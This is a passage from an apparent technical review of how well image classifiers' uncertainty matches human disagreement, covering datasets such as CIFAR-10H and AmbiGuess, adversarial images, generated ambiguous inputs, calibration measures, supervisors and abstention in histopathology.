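*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) also reports that only 54% of the correlations for pictures were statistically significant, against 88% for texts. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) found no clear correlation between human and model uncertainty. Apart from VGG after its extra training, then, these models' uncertainty predicted people's only moderately well at best.

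Singh and Pakrashi found that, on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H photographs, all eight networks chose the same class but people were divided. They call these cases a critical failure because a system that relies on model uncertainty would decide them without asking anyone. The 50.4% figure is harder to interpret.

But they count people as divided if even one of the 51 differs from the rest. If each person pressed the wrong button 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer for a perfectly clear photograph would be 1 − 0.98⁵¹, or 64%. The actual share of photographs with any disagreement was also 64%. Most of these had an entropy well below the whole set's average, which corresponds to about two dissenters in 51. The networks' most common answer was also wrong on only eight of the 5,044 photographs in question. Many of these photographs are probably clear.

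Some of the disagreement among people is real, since their second most popular answers tended to be related classes, such as dog for a cat or horse for a deer, and random mistakes would be spread more widely. The networks also disagreed with one another about three times as often on photographs that divided people as on those that didn't (22% versus 7%, and 54% versus 19% for faces).

Averaging the entropy of all eight networks gave a correlation of 0.36 for the object photographs, only slightly higher than the best single network's.

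The training labels may explain why faces gave a better match. Singh and Pakrashi point out that they trained the face networks on the majority vote of several people, while CIFAR-10 has single training labels. People also disagree much more about faces, which leaves more real variation for a network to match and makes stray answers matter less. The two datasets differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

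### What training on people's answers changes

The usual training loss explains why networks are so confident about photographs that people label differently. If the label is "cat" and the network gives that class a score of *p*, the loss is −ln *p*. The loss is 0.36 for a score of 0.7 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99, so training keeps pushing the score towards 1 even if three people in ten would have said "dog".

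Now suppose the label is the spread of answers itself, 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The loss is

−0.7 ln *p*(cat) − 0.3 ln *p*(dog)

This loss is 0.61 if the network's scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and 1.39 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. It is now lowest when the scores match the human split. Training on people's separate answers has the same effect, because the average loss over seven "cat" labels and three "dog" labels is the same expression.

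Peterson and colleagues made CIFAR-10H for this purpose. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, they trained networks on the full spread of people's answers, often called soft labels. The networks' scores then came closer to people's answers, and the networks performed better on unfamiliar pictures and under adversarial attacks.

The drawback is having to collect dozens of answers per picture, but it may be possible to get part of the benefit without them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies networks trained both to classify pictures (discriminative training) and to model which pictures are likely to occur (generative training). On CIFAR-10H, an intermediate mixture of the two matched people's answers better than either extreme, although the networks weren't trained on those answers.

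That study measures the match by the cross-entropy between the network's scores and the spread of people's answers, but cross-entropy can improve without the network ranking pictures any better. A network that is too confident on every picture can lower its cross-entropy by becoming less confident on all of them, as happens with temperature scaling. With two classes, this doesn't change the order of the pictures, so it doesn't help a tester who wants to know which ones will divide people.

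### Do the same changes affect both?

Several other experiments alter a picture to change a network's answer and then measure whether people's answers shift in the same direction.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues gave each of ten networks a layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They then altered photographs to make the networks choose the wrong class. They showed altered and unaltered photographs to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that cut short further processing. The people then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

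People made more mistakes on these photographs than on control photographs, which had the same alteration applied upside down. In a later account of what appears to be the same experiment, the difference is 4 to 9 percentage points. The upside-down alteration hardly affected networks, so it served as a check that the original alteration wasn't merely making the pictures messier.

A second control is more convincing. The researchers took a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered it towards "dog" or "cat", and made people choose between the two. Both answers were wrong, so poor picture quality alone couldn't favour either. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class more than half the time.

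Elsayed and colleagues write that the altered photographs generally don't fool people who can look for as long as they like. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found that people with unlimited time still got 13.5% of the altered photographs of cats and dogs wrong, against 8.9% of the controls. But the alterations were large enough to hide useful parts of the picture, which may explain some of the difference.

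Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used much smaller alterations, down to 2 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, and an easier comparison. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side with no time limit. In one experiment, for example, they saw two versions of an omelette photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and were asked which looked more like a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments, and in all three their choices tended to agree with the networks' scores.

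People leaned slightly toward the expected picture. With the smallest alteration, they chose it 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. A network that was not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. For individual pictures, the correlation between how far people leaned and how far that network leaned was between 0.13 and 0.29. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but an alteration that strongly affects a network usually has little effect on people.

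### How the measure can exaggerate agreement

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported much stronger agreement. They showed 200 people 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, and asked them to guess the network's label. When choosing between that label and a random one from the set, people picked the network's 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. When choosing from all 48 labels, 88% of participants still did better than chance.

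Someone who guesses among 48 labels will match the network on one picture on average, so matching it on two is enough to do better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's label for about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% by chance, and that no participant matched it on as many as half. By Zhou and Firestone's measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network.

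In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone took 100 handwritten digits with pixels altered to make a network misread them, and asked people to guess which wrong digit the network had output. They report that 89% of people did better than chance, but the average success rate was only 16%, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine remaining digits. An altered 4 that a network reads as a 7 evidently looks only slightly more like a 7 to people than like any other wrong digit.

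How often people agree with the network also depends on which wrong answers they are offered. The network labelled one pattern, an orange curve, "volcano". People can easily choose "volcano" over three random labels, but less easily over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also suggest something orange and curved. Dujmović and colleagues found that with alternatives like these, agreement across ten patterns fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network had been over 99% confident in its labels with all these alternatives available. People were using the same colours and curves as rough clues, which narrowed down the options but didn't identify a single label.

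### Adversarially trained networks

A faint pattern that people ignore can greatly change an ordinary network's score. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by altering each picture slightly to raise the network's error and teaching the network to classify the altered picture correctly. After this training, a picture must be altered more, and in a more organised way, to change the network's answer, so people are more likely to notice the alteration.

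Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the ResNet50 network. They used each version to alter photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and crab, and showed people each result for 200 milliseconds. They limited each alteration to a distance of 30, measured across all the pixels, while two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

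Altering pictures with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. When the pictures were altered with an adversarially trained version, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. When the alterations targeted a particular new class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The moderately robust version worked best, and the least robust one was clearly worse. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

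This is the best evidence that the choice of classifier determines whether a guided change means anything to people. But it also suggests that a picture at the robust network's boundary can be far from the point where people disagree. Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed about twice as strong an alteration as the network did for the same effect. If the network's scores for "dog" and "cat" tied at an alteration of size 8, people would be evenly divided at about 16, and at 8 most of them would still see a dog.

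Gaziv and colleagues also targeted two classes at once, such as frog and bird, hoping that each would get half of the answers. They describe the results as imperfect, though the network often combined recognisable features of both. Targeting two classes comes closer to making an ambiguous picture than changing one class into another does.

### Pictures that set networks against each other

An experimenter can also look for pictures on which two networks give different answers and ask people which is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced this method in *Controversial stimuli*, and Wei and colleagues later adapted it for controversial guidance. To make a picture that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, the program starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the lowest of four numbers: A's score for "7", one minus A's score for "3", B's score for "3",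 and one minus B's score for "7". Each network gives every digit a score between 0 and 1, and the ten scores need not add up to 1. If A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.02 to "3", and B gives 0.80 to "3" and 0.10 to "7", the four numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.90, so the picture's score is the lowest of these, 0.80. Golan and colleagues accepted pictures that scored at least 0.75.

When two networks confidently classify the same picture as different digits, at least one classification must differ from people's judgments. For pairs of ordinary digit networks, both usually did, because the pictures were patterns that meant nothing to people. One of the networks classified these patterns as digits even though its training had included pictures of non-digits.

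Thirty people rated 720 of the controversial pictures and 100 ordinary digits by giving each of the ten digits a probability. They could give every digit zero, so the experiment avoided the forced choice that is a problem in many of the other experiments. The model that best predicted their ratings used a separate variational autoencoder for each digit to learn what pictures of it look like, instead of learning only to tell digits apart. In a second experiment, with 60 people and CIFAR-10, a model trained both generatively and discriminatively did best, followed by two adversarially trained networks.

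No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. On the ordinary digits alone, the ranking changed, and standard networks did better than the generative ones. A network can agree with people about normal pictures but disagree about strange ones, so tests on ordinary photographs are weak evidence of whether it will agree with them about generated inputs.

A model metamer can be harder for people than the natural picture it was made from, but no harder for the network. To make one, a program records a network's internal signals at some stage as it processes a natural picture, then builds a different picture that produces the same signals. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), metamers made from late stages were often unrecognisable to people. The network's scores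 depend only on those signals, so its confidence and entropy are practically the same for both pictures. A tester therefore couldn't use any measure calculated from the scores to tell which picture people would find hard.

Other networks were often no better than people at recognising these metamers. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to the network that produced them, and a second network can help detect it.

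### Are robust training and a realistic prior enough together?

Golan and colleagues changed pixels freely, so many of their pictures resembled nothing in the training data. A generative model, such as the diffusion model Wei and colleagues used, keeps pictures close to real ones.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, combined both remedies. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and, using the same loss as controversial guidance, searched a GAN's inputs for pictures that two of the networks confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then viewed the pictures, chose between the two classes and rated how sure they were. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

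People mostly agreed with one another. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people about 86% of the time. The four networks, tested on the pictures made to target them, matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

Two networks disagreed about each picture, so every person's answer matched one and contradicted the other, and the four networks' rates of agreement with people had to average 50%. The individual rates could still have differed widely. If one network had shared people's boundaries between classes, it would have matched their answers about 86% of the time, and the networks paired with it would have scored low. But none of the four stood out, even on pictures about which all ten people agreed.

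Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the general gap between networks and people. On average, they matched individual people 67% of the time, while two people matched each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these networks matched people more closely.

Robust training therefore seems to make it more likely that a change in a network's answer corresponds to a change people can see, and a realistic prior seems to help produce pictures they can recognise. Neither puts the boundary between classes in the right place, because adversarial training constrains a network only near its training pictures, and a picture halfway between two classes usually lies well outside that range.

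### The choice of classes

In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, pictures that made two networks disagree were mostly clear to people. In variMNIST, images that made classifiers disagree were more likely to divide people than images that made a single classifier uncertain. The choice of classes may explain much of this contrast. Reznik and colleagues used eight, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car. Few shapes look much like both a lion and a container ship, so even an odd picture will usually look more like one of them, whereas a 4 and a 9 can differ by one small gap in a line.

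People's disagreements in the other studies also cluster on similar classes: 1 and 7 among the digits, cat and dog among the photographs, and neutral and sad among the faces. On FER+, the networks disagreed largely on the same pairs of emotions as people did. A tester can use this to choose classes before generating any pictures, because a pair that people already confuse is a much better starting point than a pair that only shares a decision boundary.

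It also complicates the correlations reported for photographs. Singh and Pakrashi found that deer and cats caused the most disagreement among people, and that the networks' disagreement ranked the classes in the same order. A network that is less certain about all cats than about all ships could reach a modest correlation even if its uncertainty is unrelated to which cats are hard to recognise. Calculating the correlation separately within each class would show how much of it remains without these differences between classes.

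## What does a stress test with ambiguous inputs show about a classifier?

Accuracy is a poor way to score a classifier on pictures that have two defensible labels. The pictures in the AmbiGuess test set come from a generator that does not use the classifier under test. Each has a probability for each of two digits, but only one official label. One picture from Weiss and colleagues has a probability of 0.46 for "1" and 0.54 for "6", but its official label is "1". A classifier that knew the exact probabilities and chose the likelier digit would get this picture wrong. Over the whole test set, it would be right between 50% and 62.5% of the time, because the likelier digit never has a probability above 0.625. Networks trained on similar pictures averaged 53%, so they could not have done much better.

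### Matching the probabilities or refusing to answer

A classifier can answer well by giving scores that match the label's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which stress-test guidance uses as its loss, can also measure the mismatch. If the label is 0.41 for "3" and 0.59 for "7", scores of 0.41 and 0.59 have a divergence of 0, while scores of 0.01 and 0.99 have a divergence of 1.22. Both favour "7", so they would be equally accurate.

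A measure is strictly proper if only the true distribution gets the best value. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) explains why this fails when labels are set by majority vote. The vote turns the label into "7" with probability 1, so the scores of 0.01 and 0.99 beat the correct ones. Voted labels also affect classifiers that may list several labels, with a guarantee that the list will include the right one, say, 90% of the time. On dermatology data, lists calibrated on voted labels fell short of the guaranteed coverage of experts' answers by up to 10%.

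The choice of measure can change how good a network looks. Pavlovic and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the part of Ambiguous-MNIST that people had relabelled, then tested it on pictures people had disagreed about. When trained on majority votes, LeNet was 61% accurate and its divergence from people's answers was 0.91. Training on the full spread of answers raised accuracy only to 65% but cut the divergence to 0.48.

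Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It uses only the top score and ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. It also gives a gap the same weight at every level of confidence. A classifier whose accuracy is 1 percentage point below its confidence makes 410 errors per thousand predictions instead of 400 at a confidence of 0.6, and 11 instead of 1 at a confidence of 0.999. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) shows that expected calibration error can stay small however large the risk from overconfidence becomes.

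People's answers are also not always the right target. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, even if the X-ray is ambiguous, and the doctors who read it may share a bias. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that adjusting a classifier to match its annotators can worsen its calibration to the true label.

Instead of giving a probability, a classifier can abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for passing the picture to a person. For the picture that is 0.59 likely to be a "7", answering has an expected penalty of 0.41, so the classifier should pass it on. If it wrongly scores "7" at 0.99, the expected penalty is calculated as 0.01 and the classifier answers. Abstaining can also prompt a better measurement. CREATIS-MYRIAD's *Objectives and key references* (2026) notes that a clinician who learns that an input is ambiguous can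 order other tests.

To refuse the right pictures, a classifier must rank its predictions by how likely they are to be correct. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis on classifiers that may abstain, explains why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and has a confidence of 0.8 on every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which pictures to refuse.

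Some tests score abstentions as well as answers. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test that compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know", and the scoring penalised overconfidence. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758. The totals don't show how much of that gap comes from poor judgement about when to abstain and how much from knowing less about X-rays.

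### Sixteen supervisors on four kinds of input

Weiss and colleagues used their ambiguous pictures to compare 16 supervisors, which are monitors meant to catch a classifier's mistakes. A supervisor gives each picture a suspicion score. The researchers measured how well these scores separated ordinary test pictures from ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted and invalid ones. For a digit classifier, the invalid pictures were of clothing.

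Their measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three ambiguous pictures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The ambiguous picture scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the AUCs for six of the supervisors on MNIST, averaged over four network designs with five training runs each.

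| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Entropy of 20 networks' average | 0.97 | – | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Disagreement between 20 networks | 0.84 | – | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

MDSA looks at the network's internal signals *a* for a picture and measures how far they are from those of the training pictures in the predicted class. With μ as the mean of the training signals and Σ as their covariance, the distance is

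√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

LSA uses the same signals to estimate how common such a picture is in the training data.

Softmax entropy was excellent at finding ambiguous digits and mediocre at everything else, while MDSA was the reverse. The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. Entropy had an AUC of 0.92 on ambiguous pictures and 0.61 on adversarial ones, while MDSA had 0.32 and 0.86. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several supervisors. Using both could also help sort the flagged pictures, since high entropy with a short MDSA distance suggests ambiguity and a long distance suggests something unfamiliar.

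Averaging 20 networks did not improve on one network's entropy for ambiguous digits, although it helped with corrupted and invalid pictures. The AUC of 0.84 for disagreement is more surprising, since disagreement is supposed to measure what networks have not learned from training, and these networks had trained on similar pictures. Part of the reason is that, in a two-class model, a small change in the gap between the logits changes a score p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.98, so the same random differences between networks produce far more disagreement when the score is near 0.5.

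A supervisor that could not detect ambiguity would have an AUC of about 0.5. LSA's was 0.17, meaning it rated the ordinary digit as more suspicious than the ambiguous one in 83% of pairs. Weiss and colleagues take the low values for MDSA and LSA as confirmation that these supervisors detect only unfamiliar inputs, but that alone does not explain an AUC below 0.5. Perhaps the generated digits varied less than real handwriting, which would put them closer to the centre of the training data.

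The AUC of 0.97 for entropy comes from networks trained on the mixture of ordinary digits and AmbiGuess pictures, and most classifiers in use have had no such training. When the researchers trained a DenseNet on ordinary digits alone, its average entropy on the ambiguous ones was 0.31, versus 0.96 after training on the mixture. Its average entropy on ordinary digits was only 0.03, so entropy might still separate many of the ambiguous pictures from ordinary ones, but the AUC for such a network would probably be lower than 0.97.

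The test also lacks a control for how the pictures were made. Every ambiguous picture came from an autoencoder, while every ordinary one was real handwriting. In training, the networks had seen autoencoder pictures only with labels split between classes, so they could have learned to lower their confidence whenever a digit had slight traces of an autoencoder. Clear digits made by the same autoencoders would test this. If the networks' predictions for those digits also had high entropy, the supervisor would be detecting traces of the autoencoder as well as ambiguity.

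A supervisor with an AUC of 0.97 can still raise many false alarms when ambiguous pictures are rare. It might catch 90% of the ambiguous pictures while flagging 10% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, in the MNIST test set, where Weiss and colleagues found 18 potentially ambiguous digits among 10,000, it would catch about 16 of them and flag nearly 1,000 others.

### The hubris score

A supervisor test asks whether a classifier is less sure about ambiguous pictures than about ordinary ones. The hubris benchmark by Teixeira and colleagues asks how close its scores are to 0.5. It uses pictures from AmbiGAN, a GAN guided by the average score of fifty small classifiers, and defines the hubris of a two-class model as

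hubris = 1 − exp(−KL(ŷ ‖ Ref) / KL(U ‖ Ref))

Here ŷ is the distribution of the model's scores, Ref puts all its probability at 0.5, and U spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1. A hubris of 0 is meant to indicate no overconfidence, and a hubris of 1 total overconfidence.

Taken literally, the formula is undefined for any real classifier. Ref puts all its probability on 0.5, so the divergence is infinite if ŷ gives any probability to other values. The divergence for U is infinite for the same reason, so the formula divides infinity by infinity.

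The published results fit a simpler calculation, though Teixeira and colleagues don't spell it out. It treats each score p as a choice between two outcomes and measures its divergence from an even split:

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The average of this over all pictures replaces the divergence in the formula's numerator. The divergence in the denominator becomes 0.193, the average for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under this calculation, hubris cannot exceed 0.97, the highest value Teixeira and colleagues report. Their other figures are also consistent with this calculation. The table shows the hubris of a model that gives every picture the same score.

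| Score for every picture | Hubris |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.97 |

If hubris is calculated this way, it barely distinguishes between very confident models. A score of 0.99 differs from complete certainty by only 0.01, although it allows for one error in a hundred and complete certainty allows for none.

Teixeira and colleagues tested two pre-trained networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer (ViT), after adapting each to two classes. The table shows their accuracy on real pictures and results on generated ones. Average confidence is 0.5 plus the average confusion distance (ACD).

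| Classes | Network | Accuracy, real pictures | Average confidence, generated pictures | Hubris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | ConvNeXt | 99.95% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| | ViT | 99.07% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Dress and T-shirt | ConvNeXt | 98.30% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| | ViT | 93.97% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia and normal X-rays | ConvNeXt | 95.38% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| | ViT | 90.63% | 0.91 | 0.92 |

ConvNeXt was about 3 percentage points more accurate than ViT on average, but its hubris was about 0.10 higher. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that ViT may be more reliable where ambiguity matters, such as in medical diagnosis.

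Low hubris doesn't by itself make a model good, because a model that gives 0.5 to everything has a hubris of 0. Dividing the logits by 3 would turn a score of 0.98 into 0.79 and lower the hubris from 0.95 to 0.59 without changing any answers. A fair comparison therefore needs the same model's confidence on clear pictures. If ViT is well calibrated on real pictures, its average confidence on them equals its accuracy, and its confidence on the generated pictures was about 0.10 lower for digits and 0.11 lower for clothing, but no lower for X-rays. That would mean ViT distinguished the generated digits and clothes from ordinary ones to some extent but treated the generated X-rays like any others.

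### Is ConvNeXt overconfident?

ConvNeXt's high scores are a fault only if the pictures are ambiguous, and nobody outside the research team labelled them. The fifty small classifiers were each trained on only a small share of the data, so they may have been uncertain about pictures that a large, pre-trained network can classify correctly. If a 9 is badly written but still clearly a 9, it should get a score near 1, and ViT's lower score would be the fault.

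ConvNeXt's hubris was also 0.97 on Ambiguous-MNIST, where people do find many of the pictures hard. That result doesn't settle the matter, because some of the pictures in that comparison may be halfway between an 8 and a 3, and a model that can answer only "8" or "9" should confidently choose "8" for those.

ConvNeXt may still be overconfident about the AmbiGAN digits. Its average confidence is 0.98, so at most about 6% of the pictures can score between 0.4 and 0.6, yet Teixeira and colleagues found the digits ambiguous when they inspected them. Standard training on single labels also pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even for images that people disagree about. If a panel of people split evenly on a fifth of the pictures, for example, ConvNeXt would be overconfident about most of that fifth. If they split on only a few, its confidence would be largely justified.

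No similar conclusion follows for the X-rays. A generated X-ray does not come from a real patient, so no later test can reveal a correct answer, and only radiologists could judge whether it supports both readings.

Teixeira and colleagues suggest that deeper networks such as ConvNeXt may amplify confidence from layer to layer. Two networks are too few to test this, and Hekler and colleagues found ConvNeXt underconfident on ImageNet. Adapting the network to two classes may affect its confidence more than its design does.

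### Intermediate slides in a lung-cancer test

*Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues, 2022) reports a stress test in which neural networks could withhold a prediction. The networks classified microscope slides of lung tumours as one of two types of cancer, adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The two can look alike on a standard slide, and guidelines recommend further staining to tell them apart.

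The program cut each slide into small tiles and classified each tile 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time. The average was the prediction and the standard deviation was the uncertainty. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest value of

sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions that the cut-off flags and specificity is the share of correct ones that it leaves alone. They set it using training data only, then combined the confident tiles into a prediction for the whole slide and applied a second cut-off to that.

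To make ambiguous slides, they trained a GAN on both cancers and blended the codes for the two classes. Each synthetic "slide" consisted of 1,000 intermediate tiles and had a randomly assigned diagnosis. They mixed these with 500 real slides in both the training and the validation data. When half of the data was synthetic, the AUC for telling the two cancers apart fell from 0.939 to 0.811. Some fall was inevitable because no network can predict a random label. Among high-confidence predictions, the AUC stayed between 0.945 and 0.966. At most 0.8% of the intermediate slides received high-confidence predictions, compared with 70.6% to 93.0% of the real ones.

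Like the AmbiGuess result, this one comes from networks that had trained on the same kind of synthetic image. Training on random labels pushes a network's scores for such slides toward 0.5, where random changes to the network also move the score most. The networks could also have learned to be unsure about anything the GAN had made, because every synthetic slide in the mixture was intermediate. Dolezal and colleagues could have controlled for this by adding clear examples of each cancer, which their GAN also produced.

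A network trained only on real slides gave different results. Its predictions for 1,000 intermediate pictures spread evenly from one cancer to the other. An even spread puts only a fifth of the scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and many of the other scores clearly pointed to one cancer. Dolezal and colleagues nevertheless take the spread to confirm that the pictures are intermediate.

The study's evidence from real tissue is more convincing. Two pathologists reviewed 144 real tiles from four areas of a map of the network's internal signals. Nearly all the tiles in the two high-confidence areas were clear examples of one cancer. In a low-confidence area close to the boundary, most tiles contained tumour that was hard to classify. Tiles from a second low-confidence area, far from the boundary, showed mostly healthy background tissue with very little tumour. The researchers picked the areas by hand,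 so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The review still links low confidence to ambiguity that experts can see, and shows that low confidence has other causes too.

Letting a network abstain also helped in practice. On slides from other institutions, an ordinary network that answered every case was 85.3% accurate per patient, while a network that could abstain was 97.5% accurate per patient on its high-confidence predictions. The abstaining network left up to a third of cases unanswered.

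### Confident errors

The same network did much worse on tumours that were neither type of cancer. Dolezal and colleagues gave it 4,015 slides of such tumours from other parts of the body, so both available answers were wrong. It made high-confidence predictions for 862 of them (21.5%). It also made high-confidence predictions for 1,458 adenocarcinomas from outside the lung, and about 70 of those predictions were wrong. A test of only intermediate slides would have missed all of these errors.

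Generators aimed at a classifier's low-confidence region miss confident errors by design. Suppose a classifier gives a clear picture of a 9 a score of 0.99 for "4". That score is 0.49 away from a tie, so GASTeN's loss pushes the generator away from such a picture, and a filter for scores between 0.4 and 0.6 would discard it. The test can't reveal that the classifier is overconfident, because it keeps only pictures with scores near 0.5.

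AmbiGuess and AmbiGAN avoid part of this problem because they don't use the classifier under test. They can therefore produce ambiguous pictures that the classifier scores at 0.99. But they still don't search for clear pictures that the classifier confidently gets wrong, or for meaningless ones that it confidently labels.

Pictures at the boundary sometimes point to confident errors nearby. In a hypothetical series of digits, the gap at the top of a 4 gradually closes until the digit is a 9. People are evenly divided when the gap is one pixel wide, but the classifier's scores tie at four pixels. The picture at the tie is a clear 4, which suggests that the boundary is in the wrong place. The digits with gaps of two and three pixels are also fairly clear 4s, but the classifier calls them 9s with growing confidence as the gap narrows. Weiss and colleagues use a diagram to show that if the boundary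 lies outside the ambiguous area, the classifier gets the clear pictures in between wrong. Someone has to look at the pictures to notice this, and it helps only with errors next to a boundary.

Supervisors based on the classifier's scores have the same weakness. Weiss and colleagues explain that a weak adversarial attack stops soon after the answer changes, which leaves confidence low enough for an entropy-based supervisor to detect the input. A stronger attack could raise confidence in the wrong class to nearly 100% and make these supervisors ineffective.

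Finding confident errors requires a different search. One option is controversial guidance, a search for pictures that two classifiers confidently assign to different classes. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail, Khaparde and Sethi (2025) work backwards from a classifier to synthetic pictures that it labels with high confidence even though they differ from its training data.

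Low confidence can also be deliberate. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can train it to report low confidence on chosen inputs while keeping its overall accuracy high, for instance as an excuse for denying certain people a service. Scores near 0.5 on those inputs would then not reflect ambiguity. Rabanser's defence includes a calibration audit, which can expose the manipulation because the model's accuracy on those inputs is much higher than its confidence.

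## How are the generated inputs used to describe or repair a classifier?

A stress test can produce thousands of low-confidence pictures, more than a developer can look through. Gomes and colleagues reduce them to a few examples meant to show which kinds of picture a classifier labels with low confidence. Other researchers train a classifier on pictures near its decision boundary, either to make it decline to classify them or to improve its answers.

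### From 15,000 pictures to one finding

For each of their 15 classifiers, Gomes and colleagues started with the roughly 2,100 of 15,000 GASTeN pictures that had scored within 0.1 of a tie. They looked for patterns as follows:

1. The classifier processes each picture, and a program records the signals in its second-to-last layer, just before the scores. Pictures that the classifier treats alike get similar lists of numbers.
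2. UMAP, a method that shortens long lists of numbers while keeping close neighbours together, reduces each list to between 10 and 60 numbers.
3. A Gaussian mixture model fits between 3 and 15 bell-shaped clouds to the shortened lists and assigns each picture to one of them.
4. The program picks the medoid of each cluster, which is the picture with the smallest total distance to the others. Gomes and colleagues call these pictures prototypes.
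5. GradientSHAP, an explanation method, estimates how much each pixel of a prototype raised or lowered the score.

They measured cluster quality with the silhouette score. A picture's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to the other pictures in its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the pictures in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0 means the picture lies between clusters. The averages for the 15 classifiers ranged from 0.26 to 0.52. At 0.26, a typical picture is about a third farther from the nearest other cluster than from its own, and at 0.52 it is about twice as far.

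These scores are also best cases, because the researchers tried 25 combinations of settings for each classifier and kept the one with the highest silhouette. The selected number of clusters was either small or large, with no discernible pattern, so fifteen clusters don't necessarily represent fifteen separate weaknesses.

Gomes and colleagues illustrate the method with the classifier that had the best silhouette score, a four-filter network that distinguishes 7s from 1s. All of its prototypes lacked part of the 7's upper stroke. According to the GradientSHAP maps, the top elbow and middle line raised the score for "7", while pixels in the centre favoured "1". The researchers conclude that the network has difficulty learning the upper stroke.

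The maps are weaker support for this than they seem. GradientSHAP compares a picture with reference pictures and multiplies each pixel's difference in brightness by the gradient of the score. If the reference is all black, it matches the picture where a stroke is missing, so the map will show almost nothing there. References that include complete 7s could reveal the missing stroke, but Gomes and colleagues don't say which references they used.

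Even if the pattern is real, it may not be a fault in the classifier. A 7 with half its top stroke missing looks a lot like a 1, so a good classifier should be unsure about it. The pattern could also come from the generator, if GASTeN had learned only one way to make a picture between the two digits. Restoring the stroke and checking how the score changes would show whether the stroke matters to this classifier. Testing the classifier on real 7s with short top strokes would show whether it misclassifies them.

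Gomes and colleagues judged by eye whether the prototypes were representative, what they had in common and what the maps meant. They didn't count how many of the other pictures in each cluster lacked the stroke. They list statistical checks on the prototypes as future work.

### Putting the pattern into words

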